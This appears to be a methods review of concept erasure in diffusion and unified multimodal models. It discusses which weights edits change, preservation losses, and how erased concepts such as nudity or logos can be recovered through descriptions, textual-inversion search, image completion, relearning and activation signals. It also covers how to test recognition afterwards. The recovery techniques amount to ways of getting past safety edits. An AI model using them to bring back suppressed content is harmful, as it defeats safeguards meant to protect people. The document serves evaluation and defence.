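Training on a list of related terms erased nudity more effectively than training on the single word "nudity". On Emu3-Gen, average detection was 4.8% with the list and 27.8% with the single word. Shakibania and colleagues suggest that broad concepts need a fuller description, while a brand symbol needs a precise one.

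These edits seem to act partly on the connection between certain phrases and certain images, because the wording of a prompt should matter much less if they simply deleted a visual concept. The 56 original test prompts for Coca-Cola all named the brand, as did the published examples from the 500 prompts the team added. The near-zero detection rates therefore mainly show that the model no longer draws the logo when asked for it by name. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure in diffusion models, found that erased concepts often return when a prompt describes them indirectly.

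Reusing wording from the training prompts can also distort a test of understanding. If the edited model answers "no" when shown a can and asked whether it has a Coca-Cola logo, it may be reacting to the phrase it was trained on. Asking what is on the can avoids the phrase. An erasure study should therefore publish its exact training prompts and keep their wording out of the test questions.

### Which weights the edit changes

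The next table lists the weights that each edit changed and froze.

| Edit | Changed | Frozen | Does understanding use the changed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD on Stable Diffusion | Cross-attention, or all other layers of the denoising network | Text encoder, image decoder, rest of the denoising network | The model gives no text answers |
| EAR on Janus-Pro | Five backbone layers | The other 25 layers, encoders and output heads | Yes |
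| Obliviate on Liquid | The backbone | Four vision modules | Yes |
| Obliviate on Emu3-Gen | The backbone | Token embeddings and output head | Yes, but this version is specialised for drawing |
| Obliviate on Janus-Pro | The backbone and, apparently, the image head | Photograph encoder and its adaptor, image tokenizer, image-code embeddings, text head | The backbone only |

Obliviate makes its changes with LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W in place and adds a small trained correction BA, giving W + BA. B and A are narrow matrices, so they have far fewer numbers to train than W. The researcher has to keep the correction switched on when testing understanding. Otherwise the test measures the original model, and the score won't show whether the erasure damaged understanding.

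For Janus-Pro, Shakibania and colleagues trained every layer that accepts LoRA except the frozen parts listed, so they also trained the image head, which the model never uses for understanding. If most of the erasure happened there, the backbone may have changed very little, and the edited model could still name the logo. Restoring the original image head and prompting the model to generate the logo again would test this. If the logo returns, the erasure depended on the head; otherwise, the changes to the backbone are enough to prevent the model from generating it.

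### Sparing by construction

If an edit changes only weights that the model doesn't use for understanding, the model will answer questions about photographs exactly as it did before, so the test result is certain in advance. This would be true of an edit confined to OmniGen2's diffusion transformer or to InternVL-U's image-generation head.

BAGEL is easier to misjudge because some descriptions, such as the one in *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025), mention shared attention layers, even though each expert has its own weights in those layers. An ordinary question about a photograph gives the generation expert no tokens to process, so editing that expert could change an answer only in a more elaborate task, such as one in which BAGEL draws a picture and then reasons about it. If a researcher edited the generation expert and BAGEL still named churches in photographs, the researcher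 would have learned only that the edit changed the intended weights.

The same result is more informative after an edit to the backbone of Janus-Pro or Liquid, because both models process every answer about a photograph through the changed layers, so the edit could have made naming worse. Neither EAR nor Obliviate includes text answers in its loss, so any effect on naming would be a side effect that only measurement can reveal.

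Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Z-Erase* how serious such side effects can be. They studied image generators that process text and image tokens with the same weights. When they fine-tuned those weights to suppress a concept, the models produced only noise, whichever layers they chose. These models only generate images, so the result is about weights shared between text and image tokens, not between drawing and naming. It still makes damage to shared weights a realistic possibility.

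Their solution was to apply the correction only to text tokens:

$$H'=HW+S\,H\,\Delta W$$

H contains the vectors for all the tokens, W the original weights and ΔW the correction. S is a switch that equals 1 for text tokens and 0 for image tokens. A similar switch could spare recognition by construction, even inside a shared backbone. If the correction applied only to the image tokens that a model is drawing, it would never be active while the model answered a question about a photograph. The test would then be uninformative, even though a list of edited weights would show changes to the backbone. Researchers therefore need to report when the correction is active as well as which weights it changes.

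Researchers can usually check quickly whether an edit affects the computation the model uses to understand images. They give the original and edited models the same photograph and question, then compare the models' scores for every possible first token of the answer. If the scores are identical across many photographs, apart from rounding, the edit does not affect that computation. If the scores differ, it does, even when the answers stay correct.

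### Preservation terms

Because erasure often damages other concepts, many methods add a preservation term to the training loss. This penalises the edited model for departing from the original on prompts that should be unaffected. Jiang and colleagues use

$$L_{\text{keep}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_{\text{edited}}(x_t,\varnothing,t)-v_{\text{orig}}(x_t,\varnothing,t)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_{\text{edited}}(x_t,c_{\text{keep}},t)-v_{\text{orig}}(x_t,c_{\text{keep}},t)\rVert^2$$

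Here v is the predicted direction from noise to image, and E is the average over training examples. The first part compares the two models on an empty prompt, and the second compares them on a prompt naming a concept to keep, such as "girl" when the concept to erase is "nude".

The attention term in the table is a separate penalty on the model's attention to the erased word. The researchers measured what this term contributes by erasing nudity with and without it, using 4,703 prompts.

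| Loss | Nudity detections | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 649 | 26.33 |
| Erasure | 206 | 29.65 |
| Erasure and preservation | 235 | 26.42 |
| Erasure and attention | 148 | 30.04 |
| All three | 161 | 26.46 |

Preservation brought image quality almost back to its original level but slightly weakened the erasure. Jiang and colleagues automatically adjust the balance between preservation and erasure during training, giving the preservation loss more weight when it grows faster than a set tolerance.

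For models that predict tokens, the preservation term can compare the original and edited models' token probabilities. *Closing the Safety Gap* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) penalises the KL divergence between them on prompts without the concept. The paper edits Infinity-2B, which draws an image at a series of increasing resolutions. Recognition of the erased objects in the model's images fell from 94.2% to 4.4%, while recognition of other objects barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.7%. The paper's adaptation of ESD erased the objects equally well but reduced recognition of the others to 50.3%. The two methods also used different erasure losses, so the preservation term may not account for the whole difference. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) also reports that updating a whole model of this family altered unselected concepts and the style of its images. It adds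 a term to keep unrelated concepts aligned with the original model.

EAR and Obliviate have no separate preservation term. EAR's threshold protects parts of the image that need no change, and its substitute prompts keep the rest of the scene. Obliviate relies on most tokens having little to do with the concept, which keeps their targets close to the original predictions.

All these terms preserve the model's ability to draw, but in a shared backbone they may indirectly protect understanding too. A model trained to keep drawing castles and town halls has to keep whatever it uses to represent towers and arched windows, which may be much of what it needs to recognise a church. Preserving close relatives of the concept therefore protects recognition from the edit more than preserving boats and dogs would.

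A researcher could also preserve understanding directly, by adding questions about photographs to the training:

$$L=L_{\text{erase}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{draw other things}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{answer questions}}$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. This may be sensible for a product, but it changes the experiment. If the questions include photographs of churches, training rewards the model for naming churches while it learns not to draw them. Success would show that one set of weights can support naming without drawing. It would not show that the loss of drawing leaves naming alone, because the training may have repaired the damage as it occurred or taught the model another way to recognise a church.

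It would be more informative if naming got worse even though the training rewarded it, because that would suggest the two tasks are hard to separate, at least for that method. Training on questions that never involve churches or similar buildings is a milder intervention. It helps preserve the model's general ability to read photographs, so a loss specific to churches would be easier to see, but it may still protect features that churches share with other things.

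### Choosing an erasure for this question

Liquid and Janus-Pro are the most suitable of these models, because each uses its backbone for both understanding and generation, and Obliviate has worked on both models. Liquid is probably the harder test, because its two tasks also share visual codes. Chameleon shares as much between the tasks as Liquid does, but its understanding may be too weak to show a loss. Wang and colleagues' continual-learning study found its understanding the weakest of four models, with scores below 20% on science, medical and text-reading questions.

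The first edit should not use understanding examples or try to preserve closely related concepts. If it damages images in general, the researcher can then try to preserve unrelated concepts. A version trained on questions about photographs can come last, as a separate experiment. For Janus-Pro, freezing the image head would be cleaner because the erasure would then have to happen in the backbone.

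The Coca-Cola logo is the clearest case of successful erasure from the image output, but it is a poor test of understanding because a model could identify it by reading the name written on it. Churches don't have this problem, but they are hard to erase. Xie and colleagues report that a method using four photographs per concept has difficulty erasing them. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes a method that first locates the units that respond to each concept. When five concepts were erased together, the erasure rate was 67.0% for churches and at least 89.5% for three of the others.

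A distinctive object without writing on it may be easier to erase. Shakibania and colleagues also erased everyday classes from Janus-Pro, including tench (a freshwater fish) and garbage trucks. The classifier detected none of the erased classes when one or two were erased, but when five were erased it still detected them in 47.6% of images on average. It is therefore better to erase only one concept from each copy of the model.

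EAR is useful as a second method because the researcher chooses the substitute. If churches are replaced with something distinctive, such as windmills, it would be easy to see whether the change has carried over to recognition, since the edited model might call a photographed church a windmill. Obliviate has no fixed substitute, so the same problem would be harder to spot. With either method, the researcher should set a target in advance for how rarely the model draws the concept, and stop training once it is reached, without looking at the model's understanding scores. Copies saved during training provide weaker versions of the same edit for comparison.

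An alternative to erasure is to train a model that never sees the concept in its image-generation data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes an experiment with simple scenes that removed, for example, every yellow object from this data but kept yellow in the captions and questions. This avoids the side effects of an edit, but it requires training a new model and tests something different, whether a model can learn to draw a concept without examples. Filtering is also hard to do thoroughly at full scale. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours, yet Gandikota and colleagues still found exposed body parts in 417 of its images, compared with 796 from the earlier version on the same 4,703 prompts.

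## Checking that production is lost and not merely avoided

An edited model that doesn't draw a church on request may be failing only because the prompt contains the word "church". A more thorough edit would also stop it from drawing one when the prompt describes a church without naming it. The strongest result would be a model that draws no church under any condition the researchers tried. These three results support different conclusions, and most of the evidence on unified models covers only prompts that name the concept.

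*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines concept erasure as making a model unable to recognise or generate a concept. But its experiments, like nearly all close tests of erasure, used image generators that give no text answers, so the results only show whether a model can draw the concept. Most of the experiments below used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

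### Describing the concept without naming it

*EMMA* covers 79 everyday objects, but not churches. ChatGPT wrote short and long descriptions of each object without naming it, such as a loyal companion with a wagging tail for a dog. In a check on ten objects, people always picked the right one from five options. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier found the object.

| Model | Named | Short description | Long description |
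|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 23.6 | 29.5 |

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) and MACE are two other erasure methods that mainly change cross-attention. MACE seems to erase an object almost perfectly when the prompt names it, but with long descriptions the object still appears 38% as often as it did before the edit. Since that rate fell by more than half, the edit did more than block a word, but it left a good deal of the model's ability to produce the object in place.

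Such results can only be interpreted alongside the original model's scores. With celebrities, the original model drew the right person from only 4% of short descriptions, so it had little ability to lose. The MACE model's score of about 2% is therefore weak evidence of a thorough erasure.

Descriptions also differ in how many parts of the object they name. A model asked for "a stone building with a steeple and a cross on top" might assemble something like a church from towers and crosses, even if it had lost the concept of a church. A request for "the place where a village gathers to worship on Sunday morning" names fewer of the parts, so if the model produces a church, that is stronger evidence that it has kept the concept.

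A fixed list of prompts can miss cases like these. Xue and colleagues used several language-model agents that propose a test, look at the resulting images and revise the test. The agents found 4.3% more failures than the best of five other methods based on language models, a modest gain. Because the researchers count a test as successful if even one of its images contains the concept, their approach is better for finding leaks than for estimating how common they are.

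### Avoidance and destruction

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues propose two ways an edit might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt steers the image, so the model avoids drawing churches but could still draw one. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of churches unlikely whatever the prompt. The prompt may still steer the model toward a church, but the model draws something similar instead, such as another kind of building.

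They applied seven erasure methods to ten objects, including churches, and three artistic styles. A classifier then checked for the erased objects under several conditions. The first four columns of results below show the percentage of the time it found them, so lower is better. The last column shows how often it recognised other concepts that the model should still draw.

| Method | Named | Input search | Completion, 5 steps | Completion, 10 steps | Other concepts |
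|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

ESD-x edits only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u edits the other layers. RECE repeatedly edits cross-attention to block inputs that would bring the concept back, and STEREO trains the model against such inputs. Task Vector and gradient ascent aim to make images of the concept less likely.

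With named prompts, all the methods look successful, scoring below 5%. The input search uses example pictures to look for a text input, not necessarily made of real words, that makes the edited model draw the concept. With this search, the rate for UCE rises from 4.4% to 71.2%, while the rate for gradient ascent stays at 0.6%.

A successful search doesn't prove that the model remembered the concept, because the example pictures used in the search contain information about it. Textual inversion, the technique behind the search, was originally developed to make image generators draw new subjects. Lu and colleagues did not run the same search on a model that had never learned the concept. The comparison between editing methods is more convincing, since the same search brings back far more from some edited models than from others.

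Some of that contrast may reflect general damage. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognised other concepts only 52.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% after UCE. A model that draws everything worse will also draw a recovered church worse. But damage of that size cannot explain a rate of 0.6%, so gradient ascent seems to have affected the erased objects in particular.

In the completion test, the original model begins a picture, and the edited model takes over after 5 or 10 of the 50 steps and finishes it. STEREO resists the input search well, but its rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when it takes over after 10 steps. The picture carries more information from the original model by then, so some increase is expected.

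A researcher could do the same with a unified model that predicts image tokens, giving it the first part of a church picture and comparing its completions with the original model's completions of the same fragment.

Even ordinary image-generation settings can affect how often an erased concept appears. With a common sampler that adds randomness at each step, the ESD-x model drew the erased concepts about 20% of the time from the usual prompts, compared with 3.6% in the table. The difference is large, though the two averages may not cover the same concepts. Models that predict tokens also have randomness settings, so an erasure study should try several settings before reporting that the model has stopped drawing something.

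The images the model produces instead are a weaker clue. As the edit grew stronger, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one consistent substitute, while the two versions of ESD produced more varied images. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute. EAR produces one by design because the researcher chooses what replaces the church, so this clue would be misleading for the original church edit.

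Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods work by avoidance and that no single test is enough. The second conclusion is well supported, because different searches gave different results. A search limited to prompts found the concept in only 26.8% of images from the UCE model, but for gradient ascent it found the concept in 6.5% of images, compared with 0.6% in the first search. Avoidance and destruction are better understood as ends of a range, since STEREO looks destructive in one test and much less so in another.

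### An accuracy score that includes the answer

Lu and colleagues also masked part of a picture of the concept and had each edited model fill in the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the completed pictures, compared with 77.7% for the original model. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that none of the methods, including gradient ascent, erased much of the concept.

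The mask covers a central square of 225 × 225 pixels in a 512 × 512 image, or about 19% of the area. The classifier is given the whole image, so it may recognise a church from the steeple and walls outside the mask, whatever the model drew inside. A simple control would be to classify the same pictures with a plain grey square in the gap. If the classifier still labelled 60% of them as churches, we could learn almost nothing about the edited models from the accuracy scores.

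Another measure avoids this problem by using CLIP to compare only the filled area with the concept's name. The original model scores 29.5, and the edited models range from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE. On this measure, all the edits had some effect, and ESD-u was slightly more thorough than gradient ascent, the reverse of their order on the other tests.

### Training the concept back in

If a little further training restores a concept, the edit may have left most of the necessary knowledge in place. Liu and Zhang (*Erased or Dormant?*, 2025) tested this on ten objects erased with ESD and UCE. They tried to restore each object in two ways, by reversing the direction of ESD's training and by training the model on example pictures. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object.

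| Erasure | Original | After erasure | After reversed training | After training on pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, church | 77.0 | 4.8 | 74.5 | 40.5 |
| ESD, ten objects | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE, church | 77.0 | 25.0 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| UCE, ten objects | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Liu and Zhang's text gives 59.0% for the UCE average after reversed training, but their ten individual results average 48.8%.

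Reversed training restored churches almost completely, whichever method had erased them. Recovery of other objects varied widely. After UCE, tench recovered to only 4.5% with reversed training and 29.5% with pictures, compared with 68.0% originally. The averages also include cases that were poor tests, because the original model drew a recognisable cassette player only 6.8% of the time and UCE left golf balls at 68.5%.

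Each kind of training took less than seven minutes on one graphics card. Such quick recovery suggests that the model may have kept the ability to produce the object, but Liu and Zhang did not measure how long a model takes to learn an equally difficult object for the first time. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell recovery from ordinary learning, especially when the training uses pictures of the object.

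A less obvious problem with the reversed training is where its target comes from. Liu and Zhang say the training draws on signals within the erased model, but their formula appears to take the target from the original model. If so, the training may simply have copied the concept back into the erased model. Recovery would be much better evidence that the knowledge had survived if the erased model had supplied the target.

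A fairer test would teach the edited model to draw churches and a kind of building it never knew, using the same number of pictures and training steps for each. If it learns churches much faster, it probably kept something useful about them. Psychologists use the same comparison, which they call savings, to detect memories that a person can no longer recall. The new building should be about as hard to draw as a church, or the comparison will measure difficulty instead of retained knowledge.

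Recovery after training on data with no examples of the concept would be stronger evidence. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* cites a study in which an erased concept reappeared after training on unrelated data. Such data cannot teach the model what a church looks like, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to produce one. The general problem seems to persist in newer image generators, since *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) reports that retraining restored erased concepts in FLUX.1-dev as well as in the older Stable Diffusion 1.4.

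### How much the test supplies

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024), an early study, shows how a powerful test can find "memories" almost anywhere. It covered nine erasure methods and six concepts, including churches. A diffusion model starts from random noise when it makes a picture, so the researchers took existing pictures of each concept and looked for starting noise from which the edited model would rebuild them. They found such noise for every method, and the rebuilt pictures were close to the originals.

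They also checked whether the starting noise was so unusual that the model would never encounter it. Their measure compares the noise for erased concepts with the noise for ordinary pictures, and a score of 1 means both are equally typical. The highest score, for parachutes erased with ESD, was only 2.49. Many edited models scored about the same as the original.

These results show that the edited models can still produce such pictures, but the test supplies the entire picture in advance. Rusanovsky and colleagues also cut a church photograph into small patches, shuffled them, and had a model with churches erased reproduce the shuffled image. After they put the patches back in order, the picture still matched the word "church" fairly well by CLIP's measure, although a classifier no longer recognised a church in it. The reproduction was poor, and its starting noise was less typical than for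 the intact photograph. Still, a method that partly works on a scrambled image must depend to some extent on a general ability to reproduce pictures, so its success is weak evidence that a model has kept the concept of a church.

The same caution applies to *M-ErasureBench* (2025), which reports recovery rates above 90% in one setting that used an empty prompt and access to the model's weights. Existing erasure methods held up against text prompts but largely failed when the benchmark supplied specially found text inputs or starting noise.

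*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) included better controls. The researchers recorded how the original model's internal activity changed when it drew a concept, added part of that change to the edited model's activity, and checked whether the concept returned. They also tried random changes of the same size, and counted the concept as recovered only if the recorded change worked clearly better than the random ones.

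By that standard, they recovered the concept in 40 of the 67 combinations of concept and erasure method that they could test. They recovered objects and nudity often (26 of 28) but styles and copyrighted material much less often (14 of 39). The total of 40 is generous because it takes the better result from two ways of choosing where to add the signal, which recovered 22 and 37 on their own.

A new test of one combination, cats erased with UCE, gave a weaker result. A detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for the random signal. People who judged a sample found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. In the wider study, some images that the detector counted as cats showed cat fur but no cat. Automatic recovery scores therefore need a human check, as erasure scores do.

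Shi and colleagues point out that their signal also carries information from the original model, and that the signal could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. Recovery therefore shows that the edited model can still produce a cat from such a signal, but not that it kept everything it knew about cats. If the concept is not recovered, that shows only that the signals they tried did not recover it.

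### What easy recovery implies

If the edited Janus-Pro can't draw a church when asked for one by name but can draw one from a description, the edit has blocked one route to the concept. Naming a church in a photograph starts from the image and doesn't use that route, so it wouldn't be surprising if the model still did it as well as before. The result would be useful to a developer, but it would provide little evidence that the model stores what it needs to draw a church separately from what it needs to recognize one.

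Intact naming is more interesting the harder drawing is to recover. If the model cannot draw a church from descriptions or fragments, and relearns to draw churches no faster than it learns to draw an unfamiliar building, the edit has probably damaged something that drawing needs. Naming evidently doesn't need it, or needs less of it, so the split could still be a resource artefact.

In Lu and colleagues' results, however, the three methods that best resisted the input search also did the most harm to other concepts. Similar concepts are especially vulnerable. In *EMMA*, the MACE model drew random other objects 91.6% of the time but objects similar to the erased one only 79.4% of the time, while the original drew both about equally well. An edit that stops a model from drawing churches under every condition might therefore also damage its ability to draw town halls and castles. The loss to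 explain would then be broader, so the researcher should test recognition of those buildings too.

### Minimum checks and wording

A study that claims a loss of production should include at least these checks, each with the original model as a baseline:

1. **Named requests.** Use varied prompts and several sampling settings, and decide beforehand what counts as a church. If none of 100 independent images contains one, the true rate could still be about 3%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300.
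2. **Descriptions.** Use only descriptions from which the original model reliably draws the concept, and keep them free of wording from the erasure training. Include some that describe what the thing is for.
3. **Completion.** Supply part of an image, and judge only what the model adds.
4. **Relearning.** Compare the concept with an unfamiliar one of similar difficulty.
5. **Other concepts.** Test close relatives of the erased concept as well as unrelated things.

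An input search would strengthen the case if the researcher also ran the same search for a concept the model never knew. People should look at a sample of the images from every check.

The wording of the claim can then match the evidence:

| Result | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| No churches from named requests, with no other checks | "The edited model did not draw a church when we asked for one by name." |
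| No churches from names or descriptions | "The edited model did not draw a church from its name or from our descriptions." |
| No churches in any check, and no faster relearning | "We found no tested condition under which the edited model could draw a church." |
| Churches return in one of the checks | "The edit blocks named requests, but the model can still draw a church when given a description." (Or whichever condition brought it back.) |
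| Churches disappear, but so do similar buildings | "The edit impaired the drawing of churches and related buildings." |

Even the strongest of these statements does not mean that the model no longer has the concept. Someone may later find an untried condition under which the model can still draw it, and a test of drawing cannot show what the model still recognises.

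## Testing whether the erased concept is still understood

After confirming that an edited model no longer draws a concept, a researcher still has to test whether the model understands it. Studies of erasure in unified models have mostly skipped this step. The closest is a general object recognition test that Shakibania and colleagues ran on Janus-Pro, but it does not settle whether the model still understands the erased concept.

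### What a general benchmark can miss

The test, POPE, consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", half of which have the answer "yes". Shakibania and colleagues used Obliviate to erase up to five everyday classes from Janus-Pro, merging the corrections for several classes into one model. The original model scored 87.83 on POPE, and the edited versions scored between 87.48 and 87.62. On GenEval, the image-generation benchmark, the original scored 79.38 and the edited versions scored about 74 or 75. The edits evidently did some harm to general image generation but very little to general object recognition.

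Unless the model samples its answers at random, even a small change in its POPE score shows that the edits affected recognition, so the editing method probably doesn't guarantee that recognition stays unchanged.

But the score is weak evidence about whether the model still recognises the erased objects. In its standard form, POPE uses photographs from COCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. The labels include dogs, trucks and kites, but not tench, parachutes, French horns or garbage trucks, which were among the erased classes. Churches are missing too. An edited model could fail to recognise any of the missing objects and keep its POPE score.

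Even a benchmark with some relevant questions would barely register the loss. If a share f of the questions concern the erased concept, and accuracy on those questions falls from a to b, the overall score falls by

$$\Delta = f\,(a-b)$$

If 1% of the questions concern the erased concept, losing it completely lowers the overall score by at most one point. The drop is smaller with yes/no questions, because a model that has lost the concept can still guess. If it used to answer 88% of those questions correctly and now gets 50%, the overall score falls by 0.38 points. POPE scores fell by 0.21 to 0.35 points, and a decline of that size could hide the complete loss of a concept.

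In the continual-learning study by Wang and colleagues, the models could no longer draw the first concept they had been taught, but ordinary drawing scores did not show this loss.

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that tests an edited unified model on photographs of the concept it can no longer draw, though one may exist. A small experiment could fill this gap by asking Shakibania and colleagues' version of Janus-Pro that no longer draws tench to name photographs of tench.

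### How Broca's aphasia misled neurologists

Neurologists once made a similar mistake about people with Broca's aphasia, a language disorder that often follows damage to the left frontal lobe. These patients speak slowly and leave out much of the grammar, yet they seem to follow ordinary conversation. For about a century, the usual view was that they had lost the ability to produce language but largely kept the ability to understand it.

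Alfonso Caramazza and Edgar Zurif tested this view in 1976. They gave patients a sentence and two pictures, and asked which picture matched. Some sentences, such as "The apple that the boy is eating is red," had only one sensible reading, so anyone who knew the words could work out who was eating what. Others, such as "The lion that the tiger is chasing is fat," were reversible, meaning that only the grammar shows which animal is chasing the other. The patients with Broca's aphasia did well on the first kind, but on reversible sentences they fell to about chance when the wrong picture showed the roles swapped. The problem had gone unnoticed in everyday conversation because listeners can usually guess who did what.

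These results don't show that the patients had lost a single store of grammar used for both speaking and understanding. Patients with conduction aphasia, who speak fluently, showed the same pattern in the same experiment. In 1983, Marcia Linebarger and colleagues found that patients who had trouble using grammar to understand sentences could often still tell whether a sentence was grammatical. So although an easy test can miss a loss, failure on a harder one does not prove that all the relevant knowledge is gone.

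A model may rely on plausibility, as the patients did, for instance by inferring "church" from a cross on the roof. Photographs with misleading cues can test for this, as reversible sentences did with the patients. Examples are a town hall with a pointed tower beside a graveyard, or a plain modern church between two shops.

### Tests built around the concept

No single question can show whether the model still understands churches, so a study needs several kinds of test. The table lists them roughly from easy to hard and describes how a model might pass each one without understanding much about churches.

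| Test | Example | How a model might pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no recognition | "Is there a church in this photograph?" | It says yes to every old building |
| Close alternatives | "Is this a church, a castle, a town hall or a barn?" | It rules out the other three |
| Open naming | "What kind of building is this?" | It reads a sign on the wall |
| Description | "Describe this building to someone who cannot see it." | It lists shapes and materials |
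| Parts and uses | "What would people do in here on a Sunday?" | It gives an answer that suits any public building |
| Text-only knowledge | "Where would a village hold a christening?" | It needs no image, so it can pass without recognising anything |
| Unusual views | An interior, an aerial photograph, a ruin, a child's drawing | It relies on one feature that survives in every picture |

The order is only a guess at difficulty, and one based on the original model's scores should replace it. The wrong options for the multiple-choice test should also come from the original model's results. If that model sometimes mistakes churches for town halls but never for barns, a town hall is a better wrong option than a barn.

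Descriptions are harder to score than names. One method is to delete "church" and similar words from the model's description, show the description to a person along with ten photographs of similar buildings, and ask which building it describes. Someone guessing at random would be right 10% of the time. If people can pick the right photograph from the original model's descriptions but not from the edited model's, the edited model has lost detail that a naming test might not reveal.

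Questions about uses require the model both to recognise the building and to know what happens there, so they are most useful together with the text-only test. Suppose the edited model can state in text that christenings take place in churches and correctly names the building in the photograph, but cannot say what that building is for. That would suggest that the model has kept the label but can no longer connect the picture to what it knows about churches, a loss that a naming test alone would miss.

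*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* contains a good example of a concept-specific test, though for models that never learned the concept in one of their two tasks. To test whether a model could name a concept that appeared only in its image-generation data, the researchers used 100 questions whose correct answer was always that concept, such as "yellow". The weakness of this test is that a model that answered "yellow" to everything would score 100%. Adding an equal number of questions with other answers would expose such a model.

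### Guessing and the habit of saying yes

Raw scores on different tests are hard to compare because guessing helps more on some than on others. With k equally attractive options, a standard correction is

$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{p-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

where p is the share of correct answers. A score of 60% becomes 20% on a yes/no test and 47% with four options. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses among all the options. A model that can rule out two of four buildings and guesses between the others will score 50%, or 33% after correction, without being able to identify a church.

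Yes/no tests can also overstate what a model recognizes if every picture contains the erased concept. Suppose a researcher shows the edited model 50 photographs of churches and asks each time whether there is a church in the picture. A model that answers yes for any building would score 100%. Adding 50 photographs of castles would reveal the problem, because the model would answer yes to those too.

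Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. The measure of ability is

$$d' = z(H)-z(F)$$

H is the hit rate, the share of churches for which the model outputs "yes", and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of other buildings for which it does. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell churches from the other buildings. The following models are invented.

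| Model | Yes to churches | Yes to other buildings | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.56 |
| Reluctant | 69% | 2% | 83.5% | 2.55 |
| Confused | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 |
| Always says yes | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

The reluctant model recognises 21 percentage points fewer churches than the original but tells the buildings apart just as well, because it has only become less likely to answer yes. The confused model kept its hit rate but lost half its sensitivity. A test made only of churches would rank these models in the wrong order, with the one that always says yes at the top.

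Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count of yes answers and 1 to each number of trials. For the model that always says yes, both rates become 50.5/51, or 99%, and d′ is still 0.

A recent metric shows why the other buildings matter. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to forget a concept, such as one kind of animal, and asks them whether an image contains that animal. The score is the share of answers other than "yes" for concepts the model should forget, and the share of "yes" answers for concepts it should keep. A model could get full marks without looking at any picture, by answering "no" whenever the question names the forgotten animal and "yes" otherwise. Asking about pictures that don't contain the named animal would reveal this.

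The same could happen by accident after an output-side erasure, because the training attaches new behaviour to the word "church". An edited model that answers no to every question about churches has a d′ of 0, just like a model that can't tell the difference. The probabilities of their answers may distinguish the two models. If the edited model gives "yes" a probability of about 30% for churches and 1% for castles, it still responds differently to the two kinds of building, even though it always answers no. Researchers with access to the weights can obtain these probabilities with very little extra work.

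### When the answer depends on the question format

Several teams in 2026 trained vision-language models to stop recognising particular things. These models do not generate images, so the experiments cannot show how losing the ability to generate something affects recognition of it. But they do show how much our judgement of whether a model understands a concept depends on how the question is asked.

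Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested nine forgetting methods on 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They trained two models to forget some of these and keep the rest, then tested the models on new examples. The table shows the percentage of questions about photographs that one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered correctly.

| Method | Forgotten, multiple choice | Forgotten, fill in the blank | Kept, multiple choice | Kept, fill in the blank |
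|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.82 | 82.61 | 86.69 | 76.39 |
| IDK | 65.17 | 7.83 | 53.84 | 86.92 |
| LLMU | 86.17 | 34.80 | 84.78 | 35.32 |
| RMU | 2.48 | 1.66 | 84.34 | 71.44 |

IDK trains the model to say that it doesn't know. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the model seemed to have lost the forgotten concepts almost completely, but when given a list of options, it still picked the right one 65% of the time. A study that used only fill-in-the-blank questions would have missed this.

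The results for kept concepts change the picture again. A simple way to use them is to subtract the loss on kept concepts from the loss on forgotten ones:

$$\text{specific loss}=(F_{\text{before}}-F_{\text{after}})-(K_{\text{before}}-K_{\text{after}})$$

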